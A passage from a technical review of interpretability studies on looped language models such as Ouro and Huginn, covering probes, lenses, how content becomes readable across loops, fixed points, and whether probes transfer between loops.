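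This matters little for the cycle puzzle. A linear probe can't follow a shuffled list of links by itself, and when Sesodia and colleagues ran their probes on an untrained model given the same prompts, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of chance. It matters more for the boot riddle, where "Italy" could be a loose association with "boot" and "country". A good control would mention boots and a country in a sentence where the shape was irrelevant. If "Italy" still appeared in loop 2, finding it there in the riddle would be little evidence of how Ouro solves the riddle.

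The most systematic test of the released Ouro models uses no hand-picked words. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, generated hundreds of short scenes with statements such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then asked "What color is in Bob's box?" The question doesn't mention box D, which links the two statements. After one loop, Ouro-2.6B correctly answered nearly all single-statement questions but only 65 percent of these two-step questions. After three loops, it answered 99.5 percent of the two-step questions correctly. Ouro-1.4B improved from 58 to 94 percent.

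Mu and Wang traced this improvement to the attention queries. A token's query is a vector that determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. They replaced the last prompt token's queries in every layer of loop 1 with those from the same layers of loop 3, leaving the earlier tokens unchanged. Among questions that the model got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3, this corrected 90 percent in the smaller model and 97 percent in the larger. Queries from a different question corrected 24 and 21 percent, about what guessing among four colours would give. In the smaller model, the correction only changed how the four colours ranked, since its first loop doesn't output a colour.

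Mu and Wang tested what the later queries carry by moving them between scenes in which the same person had different boxes. The model would give the colour from the donor's scene if the queries carried the answer, but would look up the donor's box in its own scene if they carried the box. The smaller model's choice matched the box in 45 percent of cases and the donor's answer in 13 percent, compared with 48 and 8 percent for the larger model. In another 35 percent of cases, the larger model gave the colour on the line where the donor's answer had been, so its queries seem to carry a position in the text as well as a box.

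These results, from 600 scenes per model, are decent evidence that an unstated link guides later computation in a pretrained looped model. But Mu and Wang didn't decode the box as a word or show where the model works it out. The effect also shrank on natural two-step questions with supporting passages. The later queries corrected 34 percent of the larger model's first-loop errors, compared with 19 percent for queries from another question. On new questions, the gap narrowed to 32 percent versus 24 percent, and the smaller model showed no clear effect. When they repeated the swap between natural questions, the larger model followed the donor's link 27.7 percent of the time, barely more than the 26.2 percent with queries from an unrelated question.

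## Where in the loop states become readable

Every hidden state in a looped model belongs to both a layer and a loop. Layer 10 in Ouro's third loop, for example, is past the midpoint of the whole computation but near the start of its own loop. Content that becomes readable "late" might therefore appear towards the end of every loop, or only after several loops. The evidence about layers is fairly consistent, but studies disagree about loops. One found that probes on Ouro improve with more loops, and another found that they slowly get worse.

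### Stages that repeat on every loop

In many ordinary transformers, early layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, middle layers produce the states that work best for probes, and late layers refine the prediction of the next word. A looped model could spread these stages across its loops, so that the first loop mixes and the last predicts, or go through every stage in each loop. Blayney and colleagues looked for these stages in Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, Parcae and a looped conversion of Llama 3.2.

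They measured mixing from the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws from itself and from the tokens before it:

mixing score = average of H(a(i)) / log(i), over tokens i = 2, 3, 4, …

Here a(i) is the list of token i's attention weights, and H is their entropy. If the third token attends equally to all three available tokens, its score is 1. If it attends equally to only two of them, its score is log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63, and if it attends to only one, its score is 0.

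On 256 GSM8K problems, the score followed a cycle that repeated on every loop. The average correlation between each loop's cycle and the profile of an ordinary model was 0.89 for the looped Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The looped Llama's high correlation is unsurprising, since it started out as an ordinary Llama. Ouro is more informative because it looped from the start of training, but its resemblance to an ordinary model is only moderate. Huginn's cycle matches no ordinary model the team knew of.

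Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's odd cycle to its normalisation, which rescales the hidden state within every layer and so keeps its values from growing very large. They tested this on the looped Llama by switching off the feed-forward step that creates its largest values. Like Huginn's, the looped Llama's stages then no longer resembled an ordinary model's, which supports the explanation.

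Some repetition is inevitable when every loop uses the same weights. Blayney and colleagues also proved that attention can't change much between loops unless the hidden states do:

change in attention ≤ c × change in hidden state

The constant c depends on the layer's weights and on how large the states can get. If a model settles at a fixed point, the cycle must therefore settle too. Ouro had not reached a fixed point after 128 loops, but over eight loops, each layer's attention was still most similar to the same layer's attention on other loops.

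Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a similar repetition in their looped models, where the same pattern of induction heads returned on successive passes through the block. Induction heads are parts of the attention step that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it.

Ouro's stages could come from its training, which computes a loss after every loop and so makes each loop behave a bit like a complete model. To check, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that always ran four loops, computing the loss only after the last one. These models also developed a repeating cycle of mixing. In versions that re-read the prompt, the last loop looked more like an ordinary model and the earlier loops looked less like one. The models were small, so I wouldn't put much weight on that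 difference.

### The best layer depends on the reader

A cycle in attention doesn't show where in a loop the hidden states are readable, so the team also decoded them. They used ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions. They joined each option to its question, ran the four resulting texts through the model separately, and decoded every layer of every loop in two ways.

The first reading averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a text and used a linear probe to turn the average into a single score, with a separate probe trained for each layer of each loop. The second reading summed the log-probabilities that the logit lens gave to the option's tokens. In both, the option with the highest score counted as the answer.

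Probe accuracy was highest in the middle layers of a loop, while logit lens accuracy rose towards the end. The middle layers therefore contain information about the right answer that a trained classifier can use but the unembedding can't yet convert into words. The comparison is imperfect because the probe was trained on ARC questions and used an average over the whole text, while the lens had no training and scored the option one token at a time.

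Probes probably do worse near the end because the last layers specialise in choosing the next word, which requires less information about the overall plausibility of a text. Wang and Reid's results fit this explanation. Their Jacobian lens, which is used to detect concepts, worked best at roughly layers 24 to 36 of 48 in each of Ouro-2.6B's four loops. In Huginn, whose loops are only four layers long, the concepts were about equally readable throughout.

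Ouro-2.6B may have more than one set of middle layers. Its 48 layers began as two copies of the same 24, and Blayney and colleagues found that each half of the loop follows the mixing stages of an ordinary Llama. The model therefore seems to go through the stages twice per loop, or eight times per token. Blayney and colleagues' ARC-Easy results come from Ouro-1.4B, which has only one copy of the 24 layers, so the exact position of its best layers may not carry over to Ouro-2.6B.

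### Into words and out again

In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens's accuracy starts fairly high, drops in the middle of the loop, and recovers by the end. The first loop has no such drop because it begins with the embedded prompt rather than a prediction.

Blayney and colleagues attribute the curve to Ouro's lack of a coda. Without one, its looped layers have to produce a finished prediction on every pass. The next loop receives a state suited to choosing a word, which its early layers convert back into one suited to further computation.

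Ouro's neurons offer some support for this account. Some neurons in a transformer mainly raise the scores of a particular set of words, and others mainly lower them. In most of the looped models the team examined, these neurons tend to be in the coda, but in Ouro they are inside the looped block. This shows that Ouro's loop contains neurons that help determine the output words. It is weaker evidence that the early layers undo the conversion, because the team identified the neurons from the weights, which are the same on every loop.

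Wang and Reid's measurements of Ouro-2.6B show that the readable region is narrow. At the end of the third loop, the logit lens picks the model's final top word for 92 percent of tokens. At the second-to-last layer of the fourth loop, it does so for only 71 percent, even though that layer is 47 layers closer to the output. Being at the end of a loop therefore matters more for reading the next word than being close to the output.

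### Ranking answers loop by loop

Kirin held the layer constant and varied the loop. The task was to pick the best of several finished answers to a question, using the linear probe that scores the difference between two answers' hidden states. The questions covered alignment, reasoning, maths, coding and logic. Some of the bad answers were real mistakes, and others were deliberately corrupted good answers. Kirin trained a separate probe for each layer and loop on 1,250 groups of answers and tested it on 600 others. Random guessing would pick a best answer 28 percent of the time.

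The main model was Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking trained further with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy at an early layer of each loop and at the last layer of loop 4.

| Model | Early layer | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Last layer, loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT | 8 of 48 | 40% | 56% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 8 of 48 | 41% | 55% | 60% | 62% | 58% |
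| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 8 of 48 | 40% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 of 24 | 46% | 52% | 59% | 60% | 55% |

In the three larger models, most of the improvement came with the second loop. By the third loop, an early layer was about as readable as the last layers of the final loop. The gain seems to come partly from completing a pass, not just from the extra layers that run before layer 8 on the second pass. In Ouro-RLTT's first loop, layer 24 scored 42 percent, barely more than layer 8, even though 16 more layers had run.

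The rise is probably smaller than it looks. At layer 8 of Ouro-RLTT, the shuffled-label control also rose, from 35 percent on loop 1 to 42 percent on loop 4, and Kirin couldn't find out why it was so high. The real probe's lead over the control grew from 6 points to 19, so about a third of its 21-point rise may have nothing to do with the quality of the answers, although the controls are rough. Always picking the longest answer or always the shortest did slightly worse than chance, so length can't explain the probe's success.

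The last column also suggests that the best layer to decode within a loop comes before the end. In Ouro-1.4B's fourth loop, accuracy was 60 percent at layer 12, in the middle of the block, and 55 percent at the end. Ouro-2.6B reached 64 percent at layer 16 and 58 percent at the end. The drop was smaller in the other two models, but Blayney and colleagues also found a decline after the middle, using different questions and a different kind of probe.

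Kirin connects the jump at loop 2 with an earlier result from Zhu and colleagues. When a transformer generates a new token, its attention step uses stored information about earlier tokens, and Ouro normally keeps a separate store for each loop. Ouro-1.4B lost almost no accuracy on GSM8K when it kept only the last loop's store, but its score fell from 78.9 to 18.7 percent when it kept only the first loop's. The first loop's states may contain little that later tokens need, or later loops may be unable to use information stored in the first loop's form, so the result doesn't clearly favour Kirin's interpretation.

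This kind of reading doesn't require looping. Kirin trained similar probes on MiniCPM-2B, an ordinary 40-layer transformer. Those probes picked a best answer 54 percent of the time on a larger test set, compared with 63 percent for the probes on Ouro-RLTT. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to looping.

### Huginn's slower rise

In Kirin's test of Huginn, the probe read the last core layer after each of the first eight loops. Its accuracy was 33, 32, 30, 36, 38, 38, 40 and 44 percent. All the improvement came after the third loop, and the final figure is only slightly above the 42 percent that a shuffled-label probe reached on Ouro. On their own, these results would be fairly weak evidence that Huginn's answers become more readable.

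Blayney and colleagues found that the accuracy of ARC-Easy probes on Huginn rose steeply for about ten loops and then levelled off. Kirin's eight loops would have ended just before that plateau. In Wang and Reid's test, however, the next word was about as readable from Huginn's third loop as from later ones. Which loop is worth reading therefore depends on what is being decoded, and Huginn seems to need more loops to judge an answer than to predict the next word.

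### Probes that get worse with more loops

*Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) got the opposite result from Ouro. It tested whether looping closes the gap between what probes can detect in a model and what the model outputs. The experiments ran four Ouro models, the base and Thinking versions at both sizes, for one to eight loops.

They trained linear probes on two tasks. The first was to judge whether an answer to a request was safe, with 8,000 safe and 8,000 unsafe examples for training and 2,000 others for testing. The second was to judge whether a solution to a hard maths problem was correct, with 16,000 solutions for training and 4,000 for testing. The probes read a layer 80 percent of the way through the model. For comparison, the team asked each model for its judgement in words. They call this self-verification, although a different model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the maths solutions.

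As the number of loops increased, the accuracy gap between the model's verbal judgements and the probes narrowed, partly because the verbal judgements generally improved and partly because the probes, which were more accurate, slowly got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that looping may degrade some of the information in the hidden states. They call this "aligning downward" and don't consider it a desirable kind of improvement.

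They also argue for treating probes as a ceiling. A model computes any judgement it expresses from its hidden states, and a probe could in principle copy that computation, so the best possible probe must be at least as accurate as the model's own words. This holds for the best probe of any kind at any layer, but it isn't guaranteed for a linear probe at a single layer, which can't copy what the remaining layers do. If such a probe becomes less accurate, right and wrong answers have become harder to separate with a linear boundary at that layer. The information might still be there in another form, or might have moved to another layer.

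### Why the two results might differ

Kirin and Chen and colleagues both used linear probes on Ouro to judge finished answers, and two of their four models were the same base checkpoints. The rest of the design differs considerably:

| | Kirin | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe decides | which answer to a question is best | whether a single answer is safe, or correct |
| Layers compared across loops | the first half of the block | 80% depth |
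| Training data | 1,250 groups of answers | 16,000 answers per task |
| Loops | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 |
| Trend with more loops | clear rise | slow decline |

No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so what follows is inference.

The number of loops is the easiest difference to assess. Zhu and colleagues trained the released Ouro models with four loops, so half of Chen and colleagues' range exceeds the number used in training. According to *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), Ouro-2.6B scored 69.0 percent on one set of questions with four loops, 66.8 with five and 64.0 with six. Ouro-1.4B's score fell by about 13 points with a sixth loop. If a model performs worse with extra loops, its hidden states could easily become less informative too.

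Work on other models suggests the same. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, varying ρ, the fraction of the old state that each loop carries directly into the next. With ρ at 0.25, the model's stages and predictions stayed stable when it ran beyond 16 loops. With ρ at 1, its states kept growing, its stages drifted, and its predictions got worse. Ouro's stages also drift after the fourth loop, which could explain a decline over loops 5 to 8 but not one over loops 1 to 4. The drift also fits awkwardly with the finding that the model's judgements in words generally kept improving.

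The choice of layers could also matter, because the two studies never compared the same layers across loops. Kirin read layer 36, the closest to 80 percent depth, only on loop 4. The late layers of loop 1 may already contain most of what layer 8 acquires only on loop 2, which would leave them little room to improve on later loops. But layer 24 is weak on the first loop, which counts against this explanation, because almost all the improvement within that loop would have to happen between layers 24 and 38.

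I think the difference in targets is the most promising explanation. An unsafe answer often contains words that mark it as unsafe, and one loop should be enough to register them. When the choice is between several answers to the same question, the question gives no clue to which is better, and choosing may depend more on following the argument. A result in Kirin suggests that the targets are distinct. When the ranking probes were used to predict which of the model's own answers were correct, their AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48, at or below chance, though the test covered just 16 questions.

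But obvious cues can't easily explain the maths probes. Chen and colleagues used solutions to problems that Qwen3-235B got right 40 to 60 percent of the time, so a probe couldn't do well merely by recognising easy problems. Correct and incorrect solutions might still differ in length or style, but a probe that relied on such cues wouldn't be expected to improve with more loops.

The amount of training data probably matters less. More data helps a probe find a faint signal, so 16,000 examples could make loop 1 look better than 1,250 groups would. But when Kirin applied a probe trained on loop 4 to the states of loop 1, the probe did no better than one trained on loop 1, which suggests that the ranking signal itself is weak on the first loop.

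### More stored facts take more loops

Timing is hard to study in pretrained models because nobody knows exactly what they have memorised. Massoli and colleagues avoided this problem by training small looped models on invented biographies. Each model had a shared block of 11 layers and learned facts about 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. They computed the training loss only after the last loop.

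To measure readable bits, the team trained a separate tuned lens for each loop to predict the correct fact instead of the model's final output. The table gives averages over five kinds of fact and five training runs. Its last column shows when the readable bits reached 95 percent of their final value, with fractions of a loop estimated by linear interpolation between neighbouring loops.

| People memorised | Loops | Bits after loop 1 | Bits after last loop | Loops to reach 95% |
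|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 | 5.67 | 8.93 | 1.99 |
| 50,000 | 4 | 1.21 | 8.93 | 2.98 |
| 100,000 | 4 | −0.11 | 8.93 | 3.77 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2.32 | 8.93 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 8 | −0.09 | 8.93 | 5.53 |
| 100,000 | 8 | −0.56 | 8.93 | 6.73 |

All six models ended up with the same amount of readable information, but those that had memorised more people took longer to get there. The four-loop models needed about 0.50, 0.74 and 0.94 of their loops. (The paper's main text prints these numbers with percent signs, but the loop counts in its appendix show that they are fractions.) After the first loop, the lens did slightly worse than guessing when 100,000 people had been memorised.

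The models with eight loops needed almost twice as many loops as those with four. Training seems to spread the lookup over the available loops, much as it spread the steps of Sesodia and colleagues' cycle puzzle. A fact that is readable at loop 2 of one model therefore might not appear until loop 4 of another that has memorised the same facts.

Massoli and colleagues tried several more restricted lenses, and larger sets of facts took longer to become readable with all of them. This suggests that the delay is not just an artefact of the lens's flexibility. The restricted lenses found less in the early loops, though, so the exact loop counts depend partly on the lens.

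Facts still became readable earlier in looped models than in ordinary ones, relative to depth. With 100,000 people, the four-loop model reached half of its final readable bits 65 percent of the way through its computation, while an 11-layer model that ran only once reached that point at 92 percent. Ordinary models of the same width, with 44 or 88 separate layers, reached it at 81 to 88 percent of their depth across the three data sets.

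### From the person to the fact

To find out what the early loops contain instead of the fact, Massoli and colleagues took six differently worded biographies of each of 1,000 people and collected the states from which the model predicts a fact. They grouped these states by person, and separately by the correct value of the fact, so that, for example, everyone born in the same city was in one group. For each grouping, they calculated how much of the variation between states it explained and subtracted what a random grouping would explain.

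After the first loop, grouping by person explained 81 to 83 percent of the variation. By the last loop, that share had fallen to between 66 and 76 percent, while the share explained by the value had risen to between 5 and 17 percent. The model evidently identifies who the text is about before it retrieves the fact. The model also separated people it had never encountered almost equally well, but their states did not group by value. A probe that can tell people apart in loop 1 therefore isn't evidence that the model has recalled anything about them.

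### Making facts readable after one loop

The delay depended on training. Massoli and colleagues trained eight more pairs of models. In each pair, one model was supervised only after the last loop and the other after every loop. The second model also had a separate normalisation step before the unembedding for each loop. In all eight pairs, supervision at every loop made the facts almost fully readable after loop 1, when the model's own output layers gave 8.89 to 8.90 bits, within 0.02 bits of the final value.

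Without this supervision, the models' own output layers scored between −1.2 and −94 bits after the first loop, so they often gave the correct fact almost no probability. The trained lens scored between −0.6 and 5.3 bits on the same states. The experiment changed the supervision and the normalisation together, so it can't separate their effects, and each configuration was run only once. But two of the pairs used the same 11-layer block and 100,000 people as before. One pass through 11 layers was therefore enough to retrieve the facts, and the original models were slow because nothing in their training rewarded finishing early.

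Early outputs from the models without this supervision were also misleading. When the team let the 100,000-person models stop as soon as they gave their answer an average probability of at least 50 percent, they stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average. Their accuracy was 4 percent with a maximum of four loops and 1 percent with a maximum of eight, compared with about 80 percent when they ran every loop. With supervision at every loop, always stopping after the first loop lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

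Ouro was also trained with supervision on every loop, so it should handle simple questions on its first loop. Mu and Wang's results fit this, since one loop was enough for nearly all their single-statement questions but not for many of their two-step ones. Supervision can evidently make a result readable on the first loop if a single pass can compute it. Comparing several long answers may take more than one pass, which would explain why Kirin's ranking probes did poorly on Ouro's first loop despite the supervision there.

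There is some evidence that training with a random number of loops, as Huginn's developers did, does not work like supervising each loop, at least in small models. Massoli and colleagues compared two released models that follow chains of stored facts. The one trained with a random number of loops answered most six-step questions by loop 2 and most twelve-step questions by loop 5, while the one trained with exactly six loops took until loops 4 and 6. But the first model had also trained for longer, on longer chains. When the team retrained both kinds and compared them at the same stage, random loop counts brought answers forward by at most one loop on short chains and delayed them by up to one loop on the longest.

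The two released models also differed in how long their intermediate steps stayed readable. In the model with a fixed number of loops, probes could still read the earlier entities in a chain after later ones had appeared. In the other model, probes could no longer read the earlier entities by the last loop, so probing only that loop would miss steps that were readable a few loops earlier.

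## Whether successive loops store content in the same form

If every loop stores content in the same form, a probe trained on one loop can read all the others. Otherwise, each loop needs its own probe, which makes loops harder to compare. When the same probe does better on loop 3 than on loop 1, the signal it reads has probably grown stronger, but a difference between two separately trained probes may only mean that one of them is a poor fit.

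### Fixed points and cycles

The simplest way for two loops to share a form is for their states to be identical. This happens at a fixed point, which for a carry loop means

f(h) = h

and for a re-read loop means f(h, e) = h, where e is the encoded prompt.

A looped block has several layers, so the state can keep changing within a loop even when the state at the end of each loop no longer changes. Suppose a block has two layers that act on a single number. Layer 1 halves the number and layer 2 adds 3. Starting from 0, the states at the end of each loop are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. From 6, layer 1 gives 3 and layer 2 gives 6 again, so every later loop repeats the same two values.

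Blayney and colleagues proved that this holds for any looped block. If the loop end has reached a fixed point, every layer has reached its own. With two layers, B1 and B2, the proof takes one step. A fixed point means B2(B1(h)) = h. Applying B1 to both sides gives

B1( B2( B1(h) ) ) = B1(h)

so B1(h) is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later.

Once a model has settled, each layer's state is nearly the same from one loop to the next, so one probe per layer is enough for those loops. It is harder to tell whether loops store content in the same form before a model settles, or in models that never settle.

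### Which models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops on maths problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state on the last loop. Huginn, the looped Llama and Parcae settled quickly, while Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. The states of about 0.02 percent of Huginn's tokens never settled but circled or moved steadily in one direction. A long system prompt that gave the model a personality raised the share to 0.14 percent. The team set the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact rates are uncertain.

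Huang and colleagues found that tokens in the same text converged at different depths in Huginn. They counted a token as converged once every further loop changed its state by less than 2 percent. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones. The state after loop 8 may therefore have settled for one token but not for the next.

Re-reading the prompt helps a loop settle, and a simplified version of the update shows why:

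h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + (nonlinear part)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over directly. Its spectral radius is the largest factor per loop by which A can stretch a state in the long run. If the radius is below 1, the old state fades and the prompt term B e comes to dominate. If the model doesn't re-read the prompt, A copies the old state, so the radius is exactly 1 and this part of the formula doesn't make the old state fade. Blayney and colleagues measured radii of 0.45 to 0.52 in three trained models that re-read the prompt. Huginn's was 0.24, but the formula doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the state inside the loop.

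Re-reading the prompt on every loop does not by itself make a network stable, since untrained networks with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation stayed unstable even when they did this. Stability also depends on training. Huang and colleagues trained re-read models with a fixed five loops and then ran them for 64. The extra loops raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25 percent when training had sent corrections back through all five loops, but by at most 2 percent when it had sent them back through only the last two.

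### The two sizes of Ouro

Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser test of settling, which compares the sizes of a state's late and early steps:

decay ratio = average size of the last steps / average size of the first steps

A step is the change from one loop end to the next, and a token counts as settled if the ratio is below 0.25. In the three models that re-read the prompt, 98 to 100 percent of tokens settled. All tokens also settled in LoopUS, which doesn't re-read the prompt but has a built-in gate that smooths its updates, so re-reading isn't necessary for settling either.

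In Ouro-2.6B, 93 to 96 percent of tokens settled, depending on the prompts, compared with 10 to 19 percent in Ouro-1.4B. The threshold made little difference to this contrast, because Ouro-1.4B's last step was still about half as large as its first. Fine-tuning Ouro-1.4B on worked solutions raised its share to between 40 and 62 percent, but the fine-tuned model's ratio was close to the threshold, so a slightly different threshold would change that share considerably.

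The common description of Ouro as a model that drifts therefore comes from its smaller version. The test shows that the state of the larger model, Ouro-2.6B, changes much less in later loops than in early ones, which matters because much of the work with probes and lenses used models of that size. But passing the test doesn't mean that Ouro-2.6B reaches a fixed point. A state whose first step has size 8 and whose later steps all have size 1.5 would count as settled, although it keeps moving. With six loops, the test compares only one late step, from loop 5 to loop 6, with the step from loop 1 to loop 2. Ouro was trained with four loops, so its training never included that late step.

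Evidence from stored attention information is less clear. If a model has settled, later tokens should be able to use the last loop's store in place of the other loops' stores. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this substitution barely affected Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B performed almost as well when it kept only the last loop's store. Until someone explains the conflict, the stores are poor evidence about whether Ouro's loops store content in the same form.

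### Attention heads keep their roles

Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. A head could perform one function on loop 1 and another on loop 3, as some heads do in looped image models. The same layer's output might then mean different things on different loops.

Olszowiec and colleagues looked for such changes in the last layer of each model's looped block. They described every head on every loop with eight statistics, such as the share of attention it gives to the previous token and how far back it attends on average. They then calculated

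movement ratio = distance a head moves between loops / distance between different heads

A ratio of 0 means a head never changes across loops, and a ratio near 1 means it differs as much between loops as it does from other heads. The ratios ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. In every model, heads were more consistent across loops than expected by chance.

About half of the movement was common to all heads, and removing that part lowered Ouro-1.4B's ratio to 0.24. The visible change in this model came between loops 1 and 2, when attention to the first token jumped from almost nothing to its final level. Such attention usually means a head is mostly inactive. The remaining movement in Ouro was nearly the same on every prompt, so it looks like a fixed adjustment for each loop rather than a response to the content.

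These statistics describe the position and spread of a head's attention but not which words it attends to, so a head can keep the same role while handling different content on different loops. Mu and Wang found something like this when they used the attention queries from Ouro's third loop in its first, which corrected most of the model's errors on two-step questions.

The same weights can also follow different numbers of links per loop. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow eight links through a graph in eight loops, scoring only the final answer. Applying the output layer after every loop showed that the model advanced mostly one link per loop on one walk and mostly two per loop on another.

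### Moving probes between loops

Kirin tested directly whether a probe works on loops it wasn't trained on. The probes, trained separately on each loop of Ouro-RLTT, were the ones that rank several finished answers to the same question. Kirin applied each probe, unchanged, to the same layer on other loops and compared it with the probe trained there.

Probes trained on loop 2 or 3 worked on loop 4 with no measurable loss. Probes trained on loop 1 lost 11 to 21 percentage points of accuracy there. This suggests that the first loop stores answer quality in a different form, and an earlier version of the paper drew that conclusion. For the version of November 2026, Kirin also moved probes in the opposite direction, and the result was very different:

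| Layer | Loop-1 probe on loop 4, compared with loop 4's own probe | Loop-4 probe on loop 1, compared with loop 1's own probe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −21 points | −5 points |
| 16 | −13 points | −2 points |
| 24 | −11 points | +1 point |

At layers 16 and 24, the differences in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. A probe that pointed in an unrelated direction would have fallen to chance on loop 1, a loss of 12 to 15 points.

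The losses on loop 4 also look less severe once we account for the improvement between loops. Loop 4's own probes are 19 to 21 points more accurate than loop 1's. A loop-1 probe is therefore about as accurate on loop 4 as on loop 1 at layer 8, and it is 6 and 8 points more accurate on loop 4 at layers 16 and 24. It still works on loop 4, but it benefits much less from the stronger signal there than a probe trained on that loop.

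Kirin's explanation is that all four loops store answer quality along much the same direction, but the first loop stores it only faintly. A simple calculation shows how this could make transfer lopsided. Suppose training recovers the shared direction with strength s, plus an unrelated error of size 1. The match between the learned direction and the true one is then

s / √(s² + 1)

where 1 is a perfect match. A faint signal with s = 0.5 gives 0.45, and a strong one with s = 2 gives 0.89. The probe from the strong loop has nearly the right direction, so on the faint loop it does about as well as the signal allows. The probe from the faint loop has a poor direction and can't take full advantage of a strong signal.

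### Other explanations for the weak first loop

The same asymmetry could arise if some features were specific to the first loop. Suppose one number in the state partly predicts answer quality on loop 1 but is large and unrelated to quality on loop 4. A probe trained on loop 1 would use this number and make errors on loop 4, while a probe trained on loop 4 would ignore it and do only slightly worse on loop 1. Kirin accepts that the result could be explained by components specific to one loop, by changes in the scale or correlations of the states, or by the probes' short training of 60 steps. The 5-point loss at layer 8 suggests that part of the information there may really be in a different form.

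The comparison has other limits. Kirin tested later-loop probes on earlier loops only in Ouro-RLTT, although loop-1 probes also transferred poorly to loop 4 in three other versions of Ouro. All the probes predicted the same thing, the quality of finished answers. Training loop-1 probes on much more data would help to distinguish between the explanations, because if the loops share a faint direction, a better estimate of it should transfer better.

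A similar asymmetry appears in *LoopICL* (2026), a very different model that loops a single transformer block to make predictions from tables of data. Classifiers trained on late loops also worked on earlier ones, but those trained on early loops failed on later ones. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to Ouro or to Kirin's ranking task, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Comparisons of whole states give some support to both explanations. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) used CKA, which measures how well two sets of states agree on which examples are close together and which are far apart. Scores range from 0 to 1 and don't change if either set is rotated. In a model with six loops, the states after loops 2 to 6 were all similar to each other (at least 0.907). The state after loop 1 was quite unlike them (about 0.33 to 0.65) but almost identical to the state before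 the loop began (0.996).

That suggests a change of form between loops 1 and 2, but the signal could also be faint because loop 1 computed little of the content that later loops hold, which may be the case if it barely changed its input. CKA also measures similarity across the whole state, so a single direction could stay the same while most of the state changes.

*Loop-μP* (2026) compared what each loop adds to the state in trained language models with eight loops. The additions from any two of the first seven loops pointed in broadly similar directions. If successive loops keep adding along similar directions, some content should grow stronger without changing form, much as Kirin suggests. The last loop's addition did not follow this pattern. Kirin's probes show no such break at Ouro's fourth loop, perhaps because Ouro is supervised at every loop, which trains all its loops for the same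 task.

Huginn's results are too weak to show whether successive loops store content in the same form. A probe trained on its first loop showed no measurable drop on loops 2 to 4 but dropped 9 points on loop 8. Answer quality was barely readable in those early loops, so the probe's score had little room to fall. Kirin doesn't report testing Huginn's probes on loops earlier than the ones they were trained on.

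### Similar maps on every loop

A probe shows whether content has the same form in two places. Wang and Reid also studied how content moves between them, using the average Jacobians behind their lenses to map earlier states to later ones.

They first tested whether every loop has the same maps. For example, they could compare the map from layer 30 to the end of loop 2 with the map from layer 30 to the end of loop 3. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

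In Huginn, the maps that lead to the ends of loops 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Shifting one set by a single loop lowered the similarity to 0.43. In Ouro-2.6B, maps at matching distances from their loop ends had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 at different distances and 0.555 for random pairs. A lens fitted to one loop can therefore be used to decode another at the same distance from the loop end, almost perfectly in Huginn and approximately in Ouro. For Huginn, researchers could fit lenses for one loop instead of 16.

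Fixed points probably explain much of this similarity. A derivative depends only on a model's weights and its current state. The weights are the same on every loop, so if the state has stopped changing, the maps must match too. Huginn's 0.9991 compares two fairly late loops and may be weak evidence about its first few. Ouro's maps were also most alike between loops 3 and 4, at 0.988, which fits the finding that Ouro-2.6B's state changes less as it loops.

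The repetition disappears when all the maps lead to the final output. In Ouro, the average cosine between these maps was 0.676 for two runs of the same layer and 0.711 for other pairs of layers, so runs of the same layer were no more alike. A layer's effect on the final answer depends on when it runs, while its effect within its own loop stays much the same.

### Losing "Italy" between loops

Wang and Reid then tested whether these maps could carry a concept from one of Ouro's loops to the next. In the riddle about the boot-shaped country, "Italy" is readable in the middle layers of both loop 2 and loop 3. They applied the map from loop 2 to loop 3 to the loop 2 state and checked whether "Italy" was still readable.

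| Route | Layers crossed | Match with the real state (cosine) | "Italy" still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B, middle layers to the same loop's end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Distance alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. The map in Qwen crossed 39 layers and matched the overall state less closely, yet it kept "Italy". Across Ouro's loop boundary, "Italy" came out about a tenth as strong as in the real loop-3 state and no stronger than an unrelated concept, while the state as a whole kept 27 to 46 percent of its size.

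Wang and Reid's explanation resembles Blayney and colleagues' account of how Ouro converts its states into words and back. Each loop decodes its results into the word-like form that every-loop supervision rewards, and the next loop encodes them again for further computation. This re-encoding is nonlinear, so an average linear map can't capture it.

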